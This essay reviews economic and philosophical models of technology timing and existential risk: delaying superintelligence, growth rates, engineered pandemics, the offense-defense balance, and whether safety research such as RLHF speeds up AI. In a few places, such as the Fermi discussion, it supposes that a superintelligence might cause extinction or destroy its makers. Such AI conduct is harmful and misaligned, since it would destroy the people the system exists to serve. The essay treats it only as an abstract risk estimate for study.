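McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, tried to estimate how much existential risk a delay in creating superintelligence would add and how much it would remove. Many of the figures come from *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of various existential catastrophes over a century. Natural hazards, nuclear war and environmental damage together give a state risk (one that accumulates over time) of about 0.003% a year. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. A year's delay would then remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. McAleese thought humanity could wait a thousand years if there were no other dangers.

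But other new technologies have step risks too. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers combine to about 8% over the century, compared with 10% for AI. The total risk from both is 1 − 0.90 × 0.92, or about 17%. If a safe superintelligence came first and removed the other risks, the total would be only 10%.

McAleese calls this the reordering strategy but objects that rushing to superintelligence leaves less time to make it safe. If each lost year adds one percentage point of risk, bringing superintelligence forward by about seven years would cancel the whole advantage of having it arrive first. McAleese would rather get the same order by slowing the other dangerous technologies, which leaves preparation time intact, but admits that this may take more coordination than the world can manage.

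Even if nobody can slow the other technologies, McAleese's figures still favour delaying AI. Spread evenly over a century, the 8% risk comes to about 0.08% a year, much less than the one percentage point that a year of safety research is supposed to remove. The conclusion depends heavily on the one-point estimate, which is a guess. McAleese says an estimate within a factor of ten is good enough, which is true when the comparison is with asteroids and nuclear war. But if the guess were ten times too high here, the benefit and the risk of waiting a year would be almost equal. The case for waiting would also weaken over time if safety research had diminishing returns.

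The estimate of state risk can also be disputed. *Superintelligence 27*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, reports an objection by Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but no sign of alien civilisations, so something must almost always prevent life from spreading through space. If that obstacle lies ahead of humanity, it probably isn't a runaway AI, because an AI that colonised the galaxy would be as visible as a civilisation that did. People should then worry more about dangers that come before AI, including ones they haven't thought of. But the obstacle may equally lie in the past, perhaps because life rarely begins, and an AI could also destroy its makers without spreading through space. The argument is a reason to distrust very low estimates of state risk, but it isn't enough to produce better ones.

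#### Whose risk counts

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what would be best for people alive now, and so reaches a very different conclusion from McAleese's. He compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

A rough calculation helps explain the difference. A little under 1% of the world's people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, each year of waiting would mean a loss for people now alive closer to 1% than to 0.003%. That loss is about as large as the gain McAleese expects from a year of safety research. Someone who also cares about all future generations would give far more weight to avoiding extinction, and so would be more willing to wait. Bostrom says in an online introduction to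 *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he left out this wider perspective, and that choosing the best date overall would require taking it into account.

Under many of Bostrom's assumptions, the best course is to move quickly until the capability exists and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, would delay earlier. It proposes holding off the development of superintelligence until 2040 so that the world can prepare, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

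### Technologies that pull others forward

Changing when one technology arrives can also change when another does, because technologies depend on each other. Sandberg gives the examples of telescopes, which need clear glass, and telegraphs, which need electricity. People can sometimes see these dependencies long in advance. In 1714, Emanuel Swedenborg noted that a heavier-than-air flying machine would need an engine powerful enough for its weight. Other dependencies are looser. A computer needs some kind of switch, but relays, vacuum tubes and transistors all work, so holding back one of them wouldn't necessarily hold back computers.

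Hastening a protective technology can also hasten a dangerous one. If a programme delivers a defence two years sooner but its discoveries also bring the danger forward by one year, the period when the danger exists without a defence shrinks by only one year. If they bring the danger forward by three years, that period grows by a year, even though the programme met its goal.

Bostrom's main example in *Superintelligence* is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. As *Superintelligence 27* summarises his reasoning, an emulation might be safer than an artificial mind because people know more about how humans behave and because it might inherit human values. But the research would teach engineers a lot about how brains work, and they might use that knowledge to build "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows parts of the brain's design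 without reproducing a person. Funding emulation as a safer substitute for AI could therefore lead to a kind of AI that Bostrom considers probably worse.

Even if emulation came first, people might still develop AI afterwards, so there would be two dangerous transitions instead of one. The second might be easier, because fast and intelligent emulations could help manage it. Bostrom concluded that emulation would probably reduce the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on the combined risk of both was unclear.

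Computer hardware raises a similar problem. Faster chips are useful for nearly everything, including communication between the people who study these risks. But Bostrom thought they would also bring machine intelligence sooner and let developers build it by brute force, with less understanding of how it works. McAleese points out that if governments hold back AI while chips keep getting cheaper, many more groups will be able to afford to build a superintelligence when the restraint ends, including some that can't pay for safety staff. Delaying one technology may do little good, or even some harm, if the technologies it depends on keep advancing.

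Early technologies also influence later ones through markets and institutions. According to Sandberg, the technology that arrives first tends to attract investment, set technical standards and shape the regulations that its successors must follow. A safer design may therefore lose to a riskier one that arrived a few years earlier, even though neither needs the other to work.

### What if history had gone in another order?

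Sandberg gives two historical examples of how much order might matter. He says there was no strong reason why vaccines or antibiotics had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, they would have prevented the massive epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. And if space rockets had come before nuclear weapons, people might have settled beyond the Earth by the time they could fight a nuclear war, making such a war much less likely to cause extinction.

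The vaccine story has some historical support. Sandberg notes that people in China were inoculating against smallpox by 1549 and perhaps centuries earlier, so inoculation didn't require modern biology. In 1803, Spain sent an expedition to carry smallpox vaccine to its American colonies, only a few years after Edward Jenner introduced it. This suggests an empire could have had reasons to share the protection. But smallpox was only one of several diseases the voyages spread, and sixteenth-century conquerors might not have protected the people they were conquering.

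The rocket example is weaker because rockets would have needed a lead of many decades to make the difference. A German V-2 rocket reached space in 1944, a year before the first nuclear test, but nobody has founded a self-sustaining settlement in space in the nearly seventy years since the first satellite. Much of the money for large rockets also came from governments that wanted to deliver nuclear warheads, so rocketry might have advanced more slowly without nuclear weapons. Sandberg claims only "some possibility" of a better outcome.

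Stories like these can show that logic and physics didn't fix the order, but not how likely the better outcome was, since nobody can rerun the century, or whether anybody at the time could have known which technology to hasten. Inventions that people demonstrably could have made sooner would be better evidence. *How high do you think state risks are at the moment?*, another discussion from the same reading group, lists some candidates, though the list's compiler admits to not having looked into them. One is penicillin. By the 1870s many scientists had noticed that certain moulds stop bacteria from growing, but doctors had no penicillin to give patients until the 1940s. If even part of that delay was avoidable, more attention or money could have shortened a period in which millions of people died of infections.

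### When a century passes in a decade

Differences in timing would matter more if technology advanced much faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which expects AI to compress a century of progress into less than ten years, considers what would have happened if everything invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived by 1935. The Manhattan Project would have begun in October 1926, and the bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the ordinary rate.

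If progress also keeps accelerating, a lead of a fixed number of months has a growing effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with two economies on the same path, one slightly ahead of the other. Suppose that each has size e^(t²) after t units of time, and that the leader is always one unit ahead. The leader's economy is then e^((t+1)² − t²), or e^(2t+1), times as large as the other, which is about 20 times at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2. With ordinary exponential growth, e^t, it would always be about 2.7 times as large. The model is about nations and companies, but the same mathematics would apply to attackers and defenders if their capabilities grew in this way.

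MacAskill and Moorhouse think that getting helpful AI "even just a few months" earlier could be enormously useful, because it might supply a great deal of research when people need it most, or arrive before the problem it is meant to solve. They also think developers have some choice about which applications of AI come first. *Preparing for Launch*, an essay from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, agrees that the order of new AI capabilities matters and argues that the United States should hasten the beneficial and defensive ones.

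If attack and defence both speed up tenfold, a two-year window lasts about ten weeks, and at a risk of 2% a year, the total risk falls from 4% to about 0.4%. But some parts of a defence can't speed up that much. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the situation to a century of normal technological change in which people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Officials still need time to understand a threat, and institutions keep to their schedules. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an important American meeting on authorising the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator had to give at least 15 days' public notice. During a similar month in a period of tenfold acceleration, attackers could make ten months' progress at today's pace.

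Military equipment can take even longer to replace. In a hypothetical scenario from a paper on international security published by OpenAI, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. The United States is planning twelve Columbia-class submarines, which carry nuclear missiles and depend on staying hidden. Before the last of them first deployed, sensing technology would be fifty years beyond what planners expected it to face at the end of its service life. Anyone expecting such an acceleration would therefore want to start the slowest parts of a defence, such as building ships, training staff and negotiating treaties, well before the acceleration begins.

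## Does faster progress in everything make the world safer?

A window of vulnerability is shorter, and so carries less risk, if attackers and defenders speed up equally. Some economists argue similarly that people would spend less time in danger if all technology advanced faster. If they are right, governments could make the world safer by funding research of every kind, without choosing between technologies.

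The mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could advance useful technologies for long without also advancing harmful ones. In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), he wrote that useful and harmful techniques are mixed up everywhere, and that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He thought attempts to separate military science from the rest worked for perhaps half a decade. The economist Matt Clancy quotes this in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024) and replies that a few years of separation could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform the world.

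### Risk per year and risk per advance

Suppose the world must pass through a dangerous period of technological development that takes 50 years at today's pace, with a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year. The chance of getting through without a catastrophe is 0.998^50, or about 90.5%. If all technology advances twice as fast, the period lasts 25 years and the chance rises to about 95%. This assumes that the yearly risk stays at 0.2% even though twice as many inventions appear each year. That is plausible if the danger comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear arsenals.

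The danger may instead come from making each new advance. If the stretch consists of ten inventions, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of survival is 0.99^10, or about 90.4%, however long the inventions take. If laboratories are less careful when they hurry, so that doubling the pace doubles the risk of each invention, then going twice as fast lowers the chance of survival to about 82%.

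The real risk probably comes from both existing technology and new work. Suppose the world makes v advances a year, and the yearly risk is 0.2% from existing technology plus 0.8% × v² from new work. The risk per advance is then 0.2%/v + 0.8% × v. This is about 1.2% at one advance every five years, falls to a minimum of 0.8% at one every two years, and rises to 1% at one a year. With these made-up numbers, speeding up would make the world safer if it makes less than one advance every two years, and slowing down would make it safer if it makes more.

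Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find in *Existential Risk and Growth* that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster progress makes people both richer and safer. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the paper, the safest rate can be finite if risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, but it stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger.

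A permanent halt would therefore be a mistake in their model. In the previous version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) imagine returning the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions a catastrophe would presumably happen. 2PM concludes from this that we shouldn't slow down at all. That goes too far, because catastrophe becomes inevitable only if the halt never ends. At a risk of 0.1% a year, a ten-year pause would add about one percentage point to the total risk, which might be worth accepting if people used the time well.

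### Why a richer world might buy more safety

None of this explains why the dangerous period should ever end. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will happen eventually, however fast technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest the risk may fall because people become rich enough to pay for safety.

In their 2024 model, A is the level of technology, which also sets the most that people can consume. Society consumes a fraction x of this and gives up the rest for safety, for example by paying for pandemic detection or banning a profitable but risky process. The chance of catastrophe per year, called the hazard rate, is

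δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ sets the overall scale, α is how strongly the danger rises with technology and β is how strongly it falls with restraint. Their simulation uses α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and people consume all they can, the hazard doubles. If they consume only as much as before, x falls to one half, and the hazard becomes 2 × ¼, or half of what it was. As long as β is greater than α, a society that is getting richer can reduce the risk without consuming less than it used to.

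How much consumption a society gives up for safety depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Economists describe this with a number γ, where the value of a little more consumption at level C is proportional to C^(−γ). If γ is 1.5, doubling someone's consumption makes the next dollar worth about 65% less to them. A poor society has urgent uses for its money, so a planner acting in its interest accepts risky technologies as they arrive. In a rich society, another dollar adds little, while a catastrophe would destroy a much more valuable future, so the planner gives up more consumption for safety.

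The hazard therefore rises at first and later falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the pattern in which pollution gets worse as a country industrialises and improves once people are rich enough to care about clean air. This can happen even if the planner cares little about the distant future, but it requires γ to be greater than 1. Otherwise the hazard doesn't fall fast enough, and a catastrophe is eventually certain.

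In their simulation, the hazard is 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. The chance of never having a catastrophe is about 65%. If technology jumped ahead by ten years, that chance would rise by only about 0.7 percentage points, because the jump would skip only ten years of a danger that lasts for centuries. With these parameters, the hazard eventually falls by just 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve.

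A permanent increase in the growth rate would help much more. Doubling it would at least halve the time spent at every level of technology, raising the chance of survival to 80% or more. Targeted work can also help more than a temporary burst of growth. If people could make every future year 10% less dangerous without relaxing their other precautions, the chance would rise to about 68%, an increase four times as large as that from the ten-year leap. The model doesn't show which of these would be easiest to achieve.

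### What the result depends on

The result applies when everything that affects the risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which dangerous technology grows like (1+t)^k, while protective policies and tools improve independently and divide the hazard by (1+t)². Total risk over all time is finite if k is less than 1 and infinite otherwise. Speeding up only the technology, from k = 0.5 to k = 1.5, would therefore make catastrophe certain in a world that might otherwise have survived. Something similar could happen if AI accelerated research while regulators and builders worked at their usual pace.

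The paper therefore gives little support to people who want to speed up one risky technology. *AI acceleration*, an article about the 2024 version in the newsletter Faster, please!, ends by suggesting that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all. But AI is only one technology, and the paper states that it isn't arguing against regulating the use of risky ones. In its model, growth makes the world safer partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

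The model also has a planner who sets safety policy well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse their result if the failure were severe and lasted long enough. They cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. One commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of a 2019 draft, also points out that fear of being conquered by a rival can make a country spend money on dangerous weapons however rich it is. Growth wouldn't remove that fear, since the country's rivals would be getting richer too.

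Good policy could also make rushing less harmful. Suppose risk comes from new advances, and the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. Without policy, a brief acceleration lowers total risk only if ζ is below 1. If society is already paying for safety, the limit rises to 1 + β/(γ−1), which is 5 with the β and γ used in the simulation. The higher limit assumes that safety measures cost the same however many experiments they protect against. Testing wastewater for new diseases works that way, but protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy does not. The economists say this part of their work is in no sense a thorough study.

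### When is growth worth the danger?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, reaches a more cautious conclusion about AI in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his basic model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of causing human extinction each year that people use it. Society can stop using AI at any time and live safely at the level of consumption it has reached.

Each additional year of AI raises consumption by 10% in every later year but carries a 1% chance of extinction. Continuing is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, when the expected loss from the 1% risk equals the 10% gain. Jones starts from a ratio of six. If γ is 1, the ratio after T years is 6 + 0.1T, so it reaches ten after 40 years. By then people are about 55 times richer, but they have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half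 years, when they are 57% richer and have run a risk of about 4%.

The growth and the danger are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how much people value extra consumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has a similar result for extinction risk that builds up as AI makes the world richer. When the curvature of utility is above 1, the planner tolerates very little risk however fast the economy grows. At 1 or below, the planner tolerates much more risk, and still more when growth is faster.

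A high γ thus makes Jones's society give up growth early, while in *Existential Risk and Growth* it allows growth to bring safety. In both models, rich people care more about staying alive than about consuming more. The models differ on whether stopping is safe. In Jones's model it is perfectly safe, and reaching a given level of technology sooner doesn't change the total risk of getting there. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the world already contains technologies that could destroy it. Someone who thinks AI is by far the largest danger will find Jones's model closer to the truth, and someone more worried about existing weapons will prefer the other model.

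### Clancy's estimates for engineered pandemics

Clancy tried to measure whether faster science is worth the danger that small groups may become able, perhaps around 2038, to engineer viruses much deadlier than natural ones. Clancy calls the period that follows the "time of perils", and compares the world as it is with one where all science stops for a year. The pause would delay the time of perils by a year, but people would also lose a year of science's contributions to income and health.

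In a simplified version of the model, a parent cares about a child and a grandchild. U is the value of a whole life, and d is the added chance of dying in each year of the time of perils. One extra year of danger lowers the combined expected value of the two descendants' lives by 2dU. A year of science benefits only the grandchild, because its effects take so long to arrive. It makes the grandchild's life about 0.125% better through higher income and 0.261% better through longer life. Science is therefore worth it if 2d is below 0.386%, which means d is below about 0.19%.

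In the full model, a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology in rich countries and another 54 to reach the average person in the world, whereas an engineered virus could spread everywhere in weeks or months. Clancy also gives less weight to later benefits, to allow for a 2% chance each year that the world changes too much for past trends to be a useful guide. Science then breaks even when d is between 0.13% and 0.15%.

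Clancy estimated the actual danger using a forecasting tournament in which 170 people debated existential risks and revised their forecasts. About half were superforecasters, generalists with a good record on short-term questions, and the rest were experts on particular risks. The figures below come from up to 89 superforecasters and just 14 experts on biological threats.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
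|---|---|---|
| Added risk of death per year (d) | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Risk of human extinction per year | 0.00016% | 0.0229% |
| Value of the long-run future above which a pause is better | 19,000 to 91,000 years of present world welfare | 95 to 472 years of present world welfare |

Both groups' estimates of d are well below the break-even level. Excluding extinction, the average dollar spent on science does 48 to 331 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and Clancy's preferred estimate is about 70 times.

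The risk of extinction can change the answer because so much is at stake. With the experts' forecasts and the more realistic model of health, Clancy's figures imply that a year of science is worth about eight days of the whole world's present welfare but carries a 1-in-4,375 chance of losing the entire future. If that future is worth more than about 95 years like the present one, the pause is better. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, whose estimate of extinction risk is about 140 times lower, but 14 experts are too few to settle a disagreement of that size.

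#### What ends the time of perils?

The calculation assumes that science can bring forward the start of the time of perils but not its end, which comes only when something else, such as advanced AI, transforms the world. An extra year's worth of scientific progress therefore adds a year of danger. If ordinary science also produces the remedy, faster science brings forward both the start and the end, and the case for it becomes much stronger.

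Clancy finds some evidence that research responds to danger. About 5% of academic papers published after May 2020 were related to COVID-19. The biosecurity experts also expected the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity to fall from 0.41% between 2030 and 2050 to 0.13% later in the century, even without transformative AI. It isn't clear how much of this decline they attributed to science.

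In an appendix, Clancy argues that faster science should also favour defence. New techniques are usually expensive at first, so governments and other large groups get new defences before small groups get cheap weapons. If a technique always takes the same number of years to become cheap, faster progress puts the large groups further ahead. But to make up for the extinction risk of one more year in the time of perils, better science would have to reduce the yearly risk by about 2%, and Clancy guesses from past gains in life expectancy that a year's progress would reduce it by only about 0.26%. And if a defence takes 54 years to spread around the world, most people will go without it for a long time.

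### Pace and direction in the long run

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) calculates that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying space settlement by more than ten million years. If humanity could one day settle other galaxies, each second of delay wastes enough energy and matter to support at least a hundred trillion human lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction loses all of it.

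Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes a related argument in *On Progress and Prosperity* (2014) that doesn't rely on settling space. Material progress must level off at some point. If the economy kept growing at 2% a year, it would be about 10^86 times larger in ten thousand years, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Faster growth today brings that point closer but doesn't make life any better for people who live after it.

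If civilisation lasts a million years after it levels off, reaching that plateau a year sooner adds one part in a million to the total. Raising the chance of reaching it at all by 0.0001 percentage points is worth just as much. Changing what kind of civilisation it becomes could also matter for the whole million years. On this view, the direction of progress matters much more than its pace.

This means that, in the long run, the ordinary benefits of growth matter very little compared with its effect on risk. It doesn't refute Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument that faster growth makes survival more likely. In their model too, when γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good life can get, so the benefits of faster growth come mostly in the near future, while the loss from a catastrophe is permanent.

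### The people who die in the meantime

These arguments give equal weight to people who may never exist. In his 2026 paper on superintelligence, Bostrom considers only people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence could raise that to about 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy as long as (1−x) × 1,400 is greater than 40. Bostrom concludes that people would gain on average from launching it at any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to their lives, the limit would be 33%.

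That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When people can wait for safer systems, Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because the risk soon becomes small, and so does very slow progress, because waiting reduces the risk very little. Old or ill people have reason to want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

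The best length of delay also depends on the death rate. These models give everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. If launching today had a 50% chance of killing everyone, waiting a year would be worthwhile only if it lowered that chance by about 1.2 percentage points. McAleese guesses that the risk would fall by one point a year, which is just short of that. But the actual death rate is lower than 1 in 40, because most people are not close to death. The 170,000 deaths a day are about 0.8% of the world's population a year. At that rate, an improvement of 0.3 points would be enough, so waiting would be worthwhile under McAleese's guess, at least at first.

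Some readers objected to judging the question only by the effects on people now alive. Many people want humanity to continue and their children to have good lives, even if that leaves them somewhat worse off themselves. Bostrom replied that concern for one's children does favour waiting, but that people also care about their parents, which is a reason for haste.

Bostrom acknowledges that extending life without superintelligence could greatly change the best date for superintelligence, though another reader complained that he pays this possibility too little attention. Suppose people became confident that medicine would reduce deaths from ageing by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than ten years does now. Hastening treatments for ageing could therefore make a long delay much easier to justify, even for someone who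 cares only about people alive today.

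## Can anyone tell in advance which technologies will protect?

Hastening protective technologies requires people to recognise them, sometimes decades before anyone has built them. Some technologies clearly reduce risk, and Nielsen gives the examples of flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft. But he has found that well-informed people disagree about many newer technologies, and that people on both sides often call their answer obvious. Funders increasingly pay for work because they believe it is protective, and he worries that some of it will create more problems than it solves.

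### Nielsen's contested cases

One contested case is a nuclear second-strike force, meaning weapons that would survive an enemy's first attack and let a country retaliate. People can call it offensive because it could devastate another country, or defensive because it discourages others from using nuclear weapons. Nielsen thinks the answer may depend on the owner's institutions, its military doctrine and how easily the country could use the same weapons to strike first.

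When President Ronald Reagan proposed a missile shield for the United States in the 1980s, many analysts argued that it would make nuclear war more likely, even though a shield only stops incoming missiles. Suppose two rival countries have 1,000 warheads each, and whichever strikes first can destroy 90% of the other's before launch. The victim can still retaliate with 100 warheads, which is enough to deter an attack. If one country builds a shield that can stop 100 warheads, it can strike first and suffer no retaliation. But if its rival strikes first with all 1,000, 900 get through. The shield therefore works against this rival only if its owner attacks first. The rival knows this, and in a crisis it may launch early because it expects to lose its weapons if it waits. The same shield would be purely protective against a single missile launched by accident.

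Whether the other three technologies protect people depends more on who controls them. Brain–computer interfaces, devices that let a brain exchange signals with a computer, might help people keep up with advanced AI, or they might give companies and governments a way to influence what people think. An army with a vaccine could withhold it from its enemies and then spread the disease, though Nielsen still considers vaccines protective overall. Geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate on a large scale, could limit global warming. But Alan Robock, who studies its effects on the atmosphere, has warned that it might disrupt the Indian monsoon and so threaten the food supply of much of the world's population.

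Nielsen and Bostrom may disagree less about geoengineering than it seems. Nielsen cites Bostrom as someone who treats it as obviously dangerous, but Bostrom's 2019 paper warned only against forms that would let individuals drastically change the climate on their own. They disagree more about surveillance. In 2002, Bostrom listed it among the technologies most worth pursuing because it would make dangerous activities easier to police. Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default and notes that many people see it as a tool of tyranny.

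In most of these cases, people roughly agree on what the technology could do. They disagree about who would use it and how others would respond, and engineers can't find out either by testing a prototype.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a more general difficulty in 1980. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him as adding that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

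Refrigerator coolants are a good example. Early refrigerators used coolants such as ammonia, which is poisonous if it leaks. Around 1930, chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were neither toxic nor flammable, and manufacturers switched to them. This substitute technology did protect people in their kitchens. In 1974, two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. By then companies were also using them in spray cans and foams, and governments didn't agree on a treaty to limit them until 1987. A funder in 1930 who wanted to hasten protective technology would have had good reason to choose CFCs.

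The dilemma is a particular problem for anyone who steers technology by funding research, because they must act when people know least. Collingridge didn't think this made control hopeless. According to Genus and Stirling, he recommended keeping several technical options open and making mistakes easier to correct. For example, a system made up of many small units is easier to change than one that depends on a few large plants with specialised, expensive infrastructure. On this approach, a funder needs to know how hard a technology would be to abandon, even without foreseeing everything it will do.

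Some decisions are difficult to reverse even at the research stage. Sandberg describes how Pyotr Ufimtsev worked in the Soviet Union in the 1960s on surfaces that don't reflect radar. Officials told him that the work had no significant military or economic value, and military censors let him publish it openly. American engineers translated his book and used it in developing stealth bombers. The censors, whose job was to recognise weapon technologies, had failed to recognise this one, and they couldn't take the book back.

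Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, made a different kind of mistake. He knew what the gun could do to soldiers, but he was wrong about how governments would react to it. When Havelock Ellis asked whether the gun would make war more terrible, Maxim replied that it would "make war impossible".

### When anticipation works

Sandberg concedes that such judgements are often unreliable but thinks they are sometimes possible. Solar power is roughly good, and a new toxin that persists in the environment is roughly bad. Even so, *The low‐carbon risk society* describes twelve ways in which solar energy reduces one risk while creating or shifting another, and twelve each for electric vehicles and for making buildings more energy-efficient. But a funder only has to judge whether solar power is safer than the coal it replaces, which is much easier than listing everything it will do.

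Sandberg, drawing partly on Sandbrink et al., writes that a technology's effects are easier to anticipate in some cases, such as when the risk comes from a defining feature of the technology. Nuclear reactions release millions of times more energy than chemical reactions in the same mass of material, so physicists could tell long before they built a nuclear bomb that it would be far more destructive than any other bomb. Similarly, an experiment designed to make a dangerous virus more transmissible has an obvious risk of accidents and misuse.

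Anticipation is also easier when a technology improves in small steps. Anyone familiar with earlier language software could foresee that large language models would help people write scams and disinformation. The cost of reading DNA has fallen so steadily that Sandberg expects it to become nearly impossible to keep one's genome private. This reasoning is less useful when there is no earlier version to learn from. *Anticipatory Methods for the Emergence of Radically New Technologies* describes forecasts based on past trends as often ill-suited to such inventions.

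Finally, if a technology spreads slowly or unevenly, people can observe its effects where it arrives first, as they did with cars. Even if the technology is hard to control by then, as in Collingridge's dilemma, people can sometimes add a protective technology without controlling the original one. Carmakers introduced seat belts when millions of cars were already on the road.

These conditions seem better suited to identifying dangers than to identifying protection. Physicists could estimate from the energy in a uranium nucleus how destructive a bomb would be, but not whether a second-strike force would keep the peace. Sandberg is more optimistic, because people often disagree about whether a technology is good or bad but disagree less about what would make it safer. People on both sides of the argument over virus experiments, for example, can support better vaccines. This is probably most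 true of accidents and natural hazards, which don't anticipate defenses. A government that expects its rival to build a missile shield, by contrast, might attack sooner.

### A balance that can reverse

Even when people know how a weapon works, whether it favours attackers or defenders may depend on how much of it both sides have. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that changes in quantity may be easier to predict than changes in kind, because soldiers discover the best tactics for a new kind of weapon partly by trial and error. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that growth on both sides can help attackers at first and defenders later.

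The simplest example is an invasion across a border with ten places to attack. At most one unit of troops can usefully fight at each place, and attackers need more than twice as many troops as the defenders have there to break through. The defenders don't know where the attack will come, so they spread out evenly, while the attackers concentrate their troops.

If each army has one unit, the defenders have only 0.1 units at each place. The attackers send their whole army to one place, lose 0.2 units in the fighting and get 0.8 through. The table shows what happens as both armies grow equally.

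| Size of each army | Defenders at each place | Attackers who get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

For equal armies of size A, up to five units, the number of attacking units that get through is A × (1 − 2A/10). Increasing the size of both armies helps the attackers at first because the attackers can break through in more places. But they can put at most one unit in any place, so once the defenders have half a unit everywhere, there are no weak points left.

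Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of the Maginot Line, fortifications France built along part of its eastern border before the Second World War. Partly because of the cost, the line didn't cover the border with Belgium, and the German invasion took advantage of the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if France and Germany had both spent twice as much.

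They find the same pattern when attackers and defenders search the same software for undiscovered flaws, since defenders who find nearly all the flaws leave few for anyone else. But *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that defenders may not be able to afford to run the most powerful AI across all their systems, while an attacker can choose one part to target.

The balance doesn't always reverse. It does in these models because defenders can eventually cover every point of attack, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible for a warship under missile attack. If A missiles face D interceptors, each with a probability P of stopping its target, about A × (1−P)^(D/A) missiles get through. With equal numbers on each side and P at 80%, 2 out of 10 missiles get through, or 20 out of 100, and the number keeps growing with the size of the attack. A large enough wall of interceptors would stop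 every missile, but the interceptors would probably get in each other's way first.

So a funder can't always label a technology as permanently offensive or defensive. Cheap military drones might help attackers when each side has hundreds and defenders when each side has millions, though nobody knows whether defensive drones could fill the air around a target. In these models, giving more of a technology only to defenders helps them at every level, but funders can rarely count on only defenders getting it. Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, studied Stuxnet, a cyberattack on an Iranian nuclear facility, and concluded that the balance depends not just on the equipment but also on the skill of the organisations involved and how much each side values the outcome.

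### Does AI safety research also speed up AI?

Research on making AI safe may bring more powerful systems sooner, even though it seems like an obvious thing to hasten. An AI system that does what people ask is more useful, so it attracts more customers and investment, which may speed up development. Nielsen is one of many people who think that some safety work has plausibly had this effect.

Much of the dispute concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare answers from a language model and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to give answers that the second model rates highly. Researchers concerned about AI safety helped develop the method to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. It also proved very valuable commercially. In 2022, OpenAI announced that people preferred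 the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Later that year, the company released ChatGPT, which it had trained with the same method.

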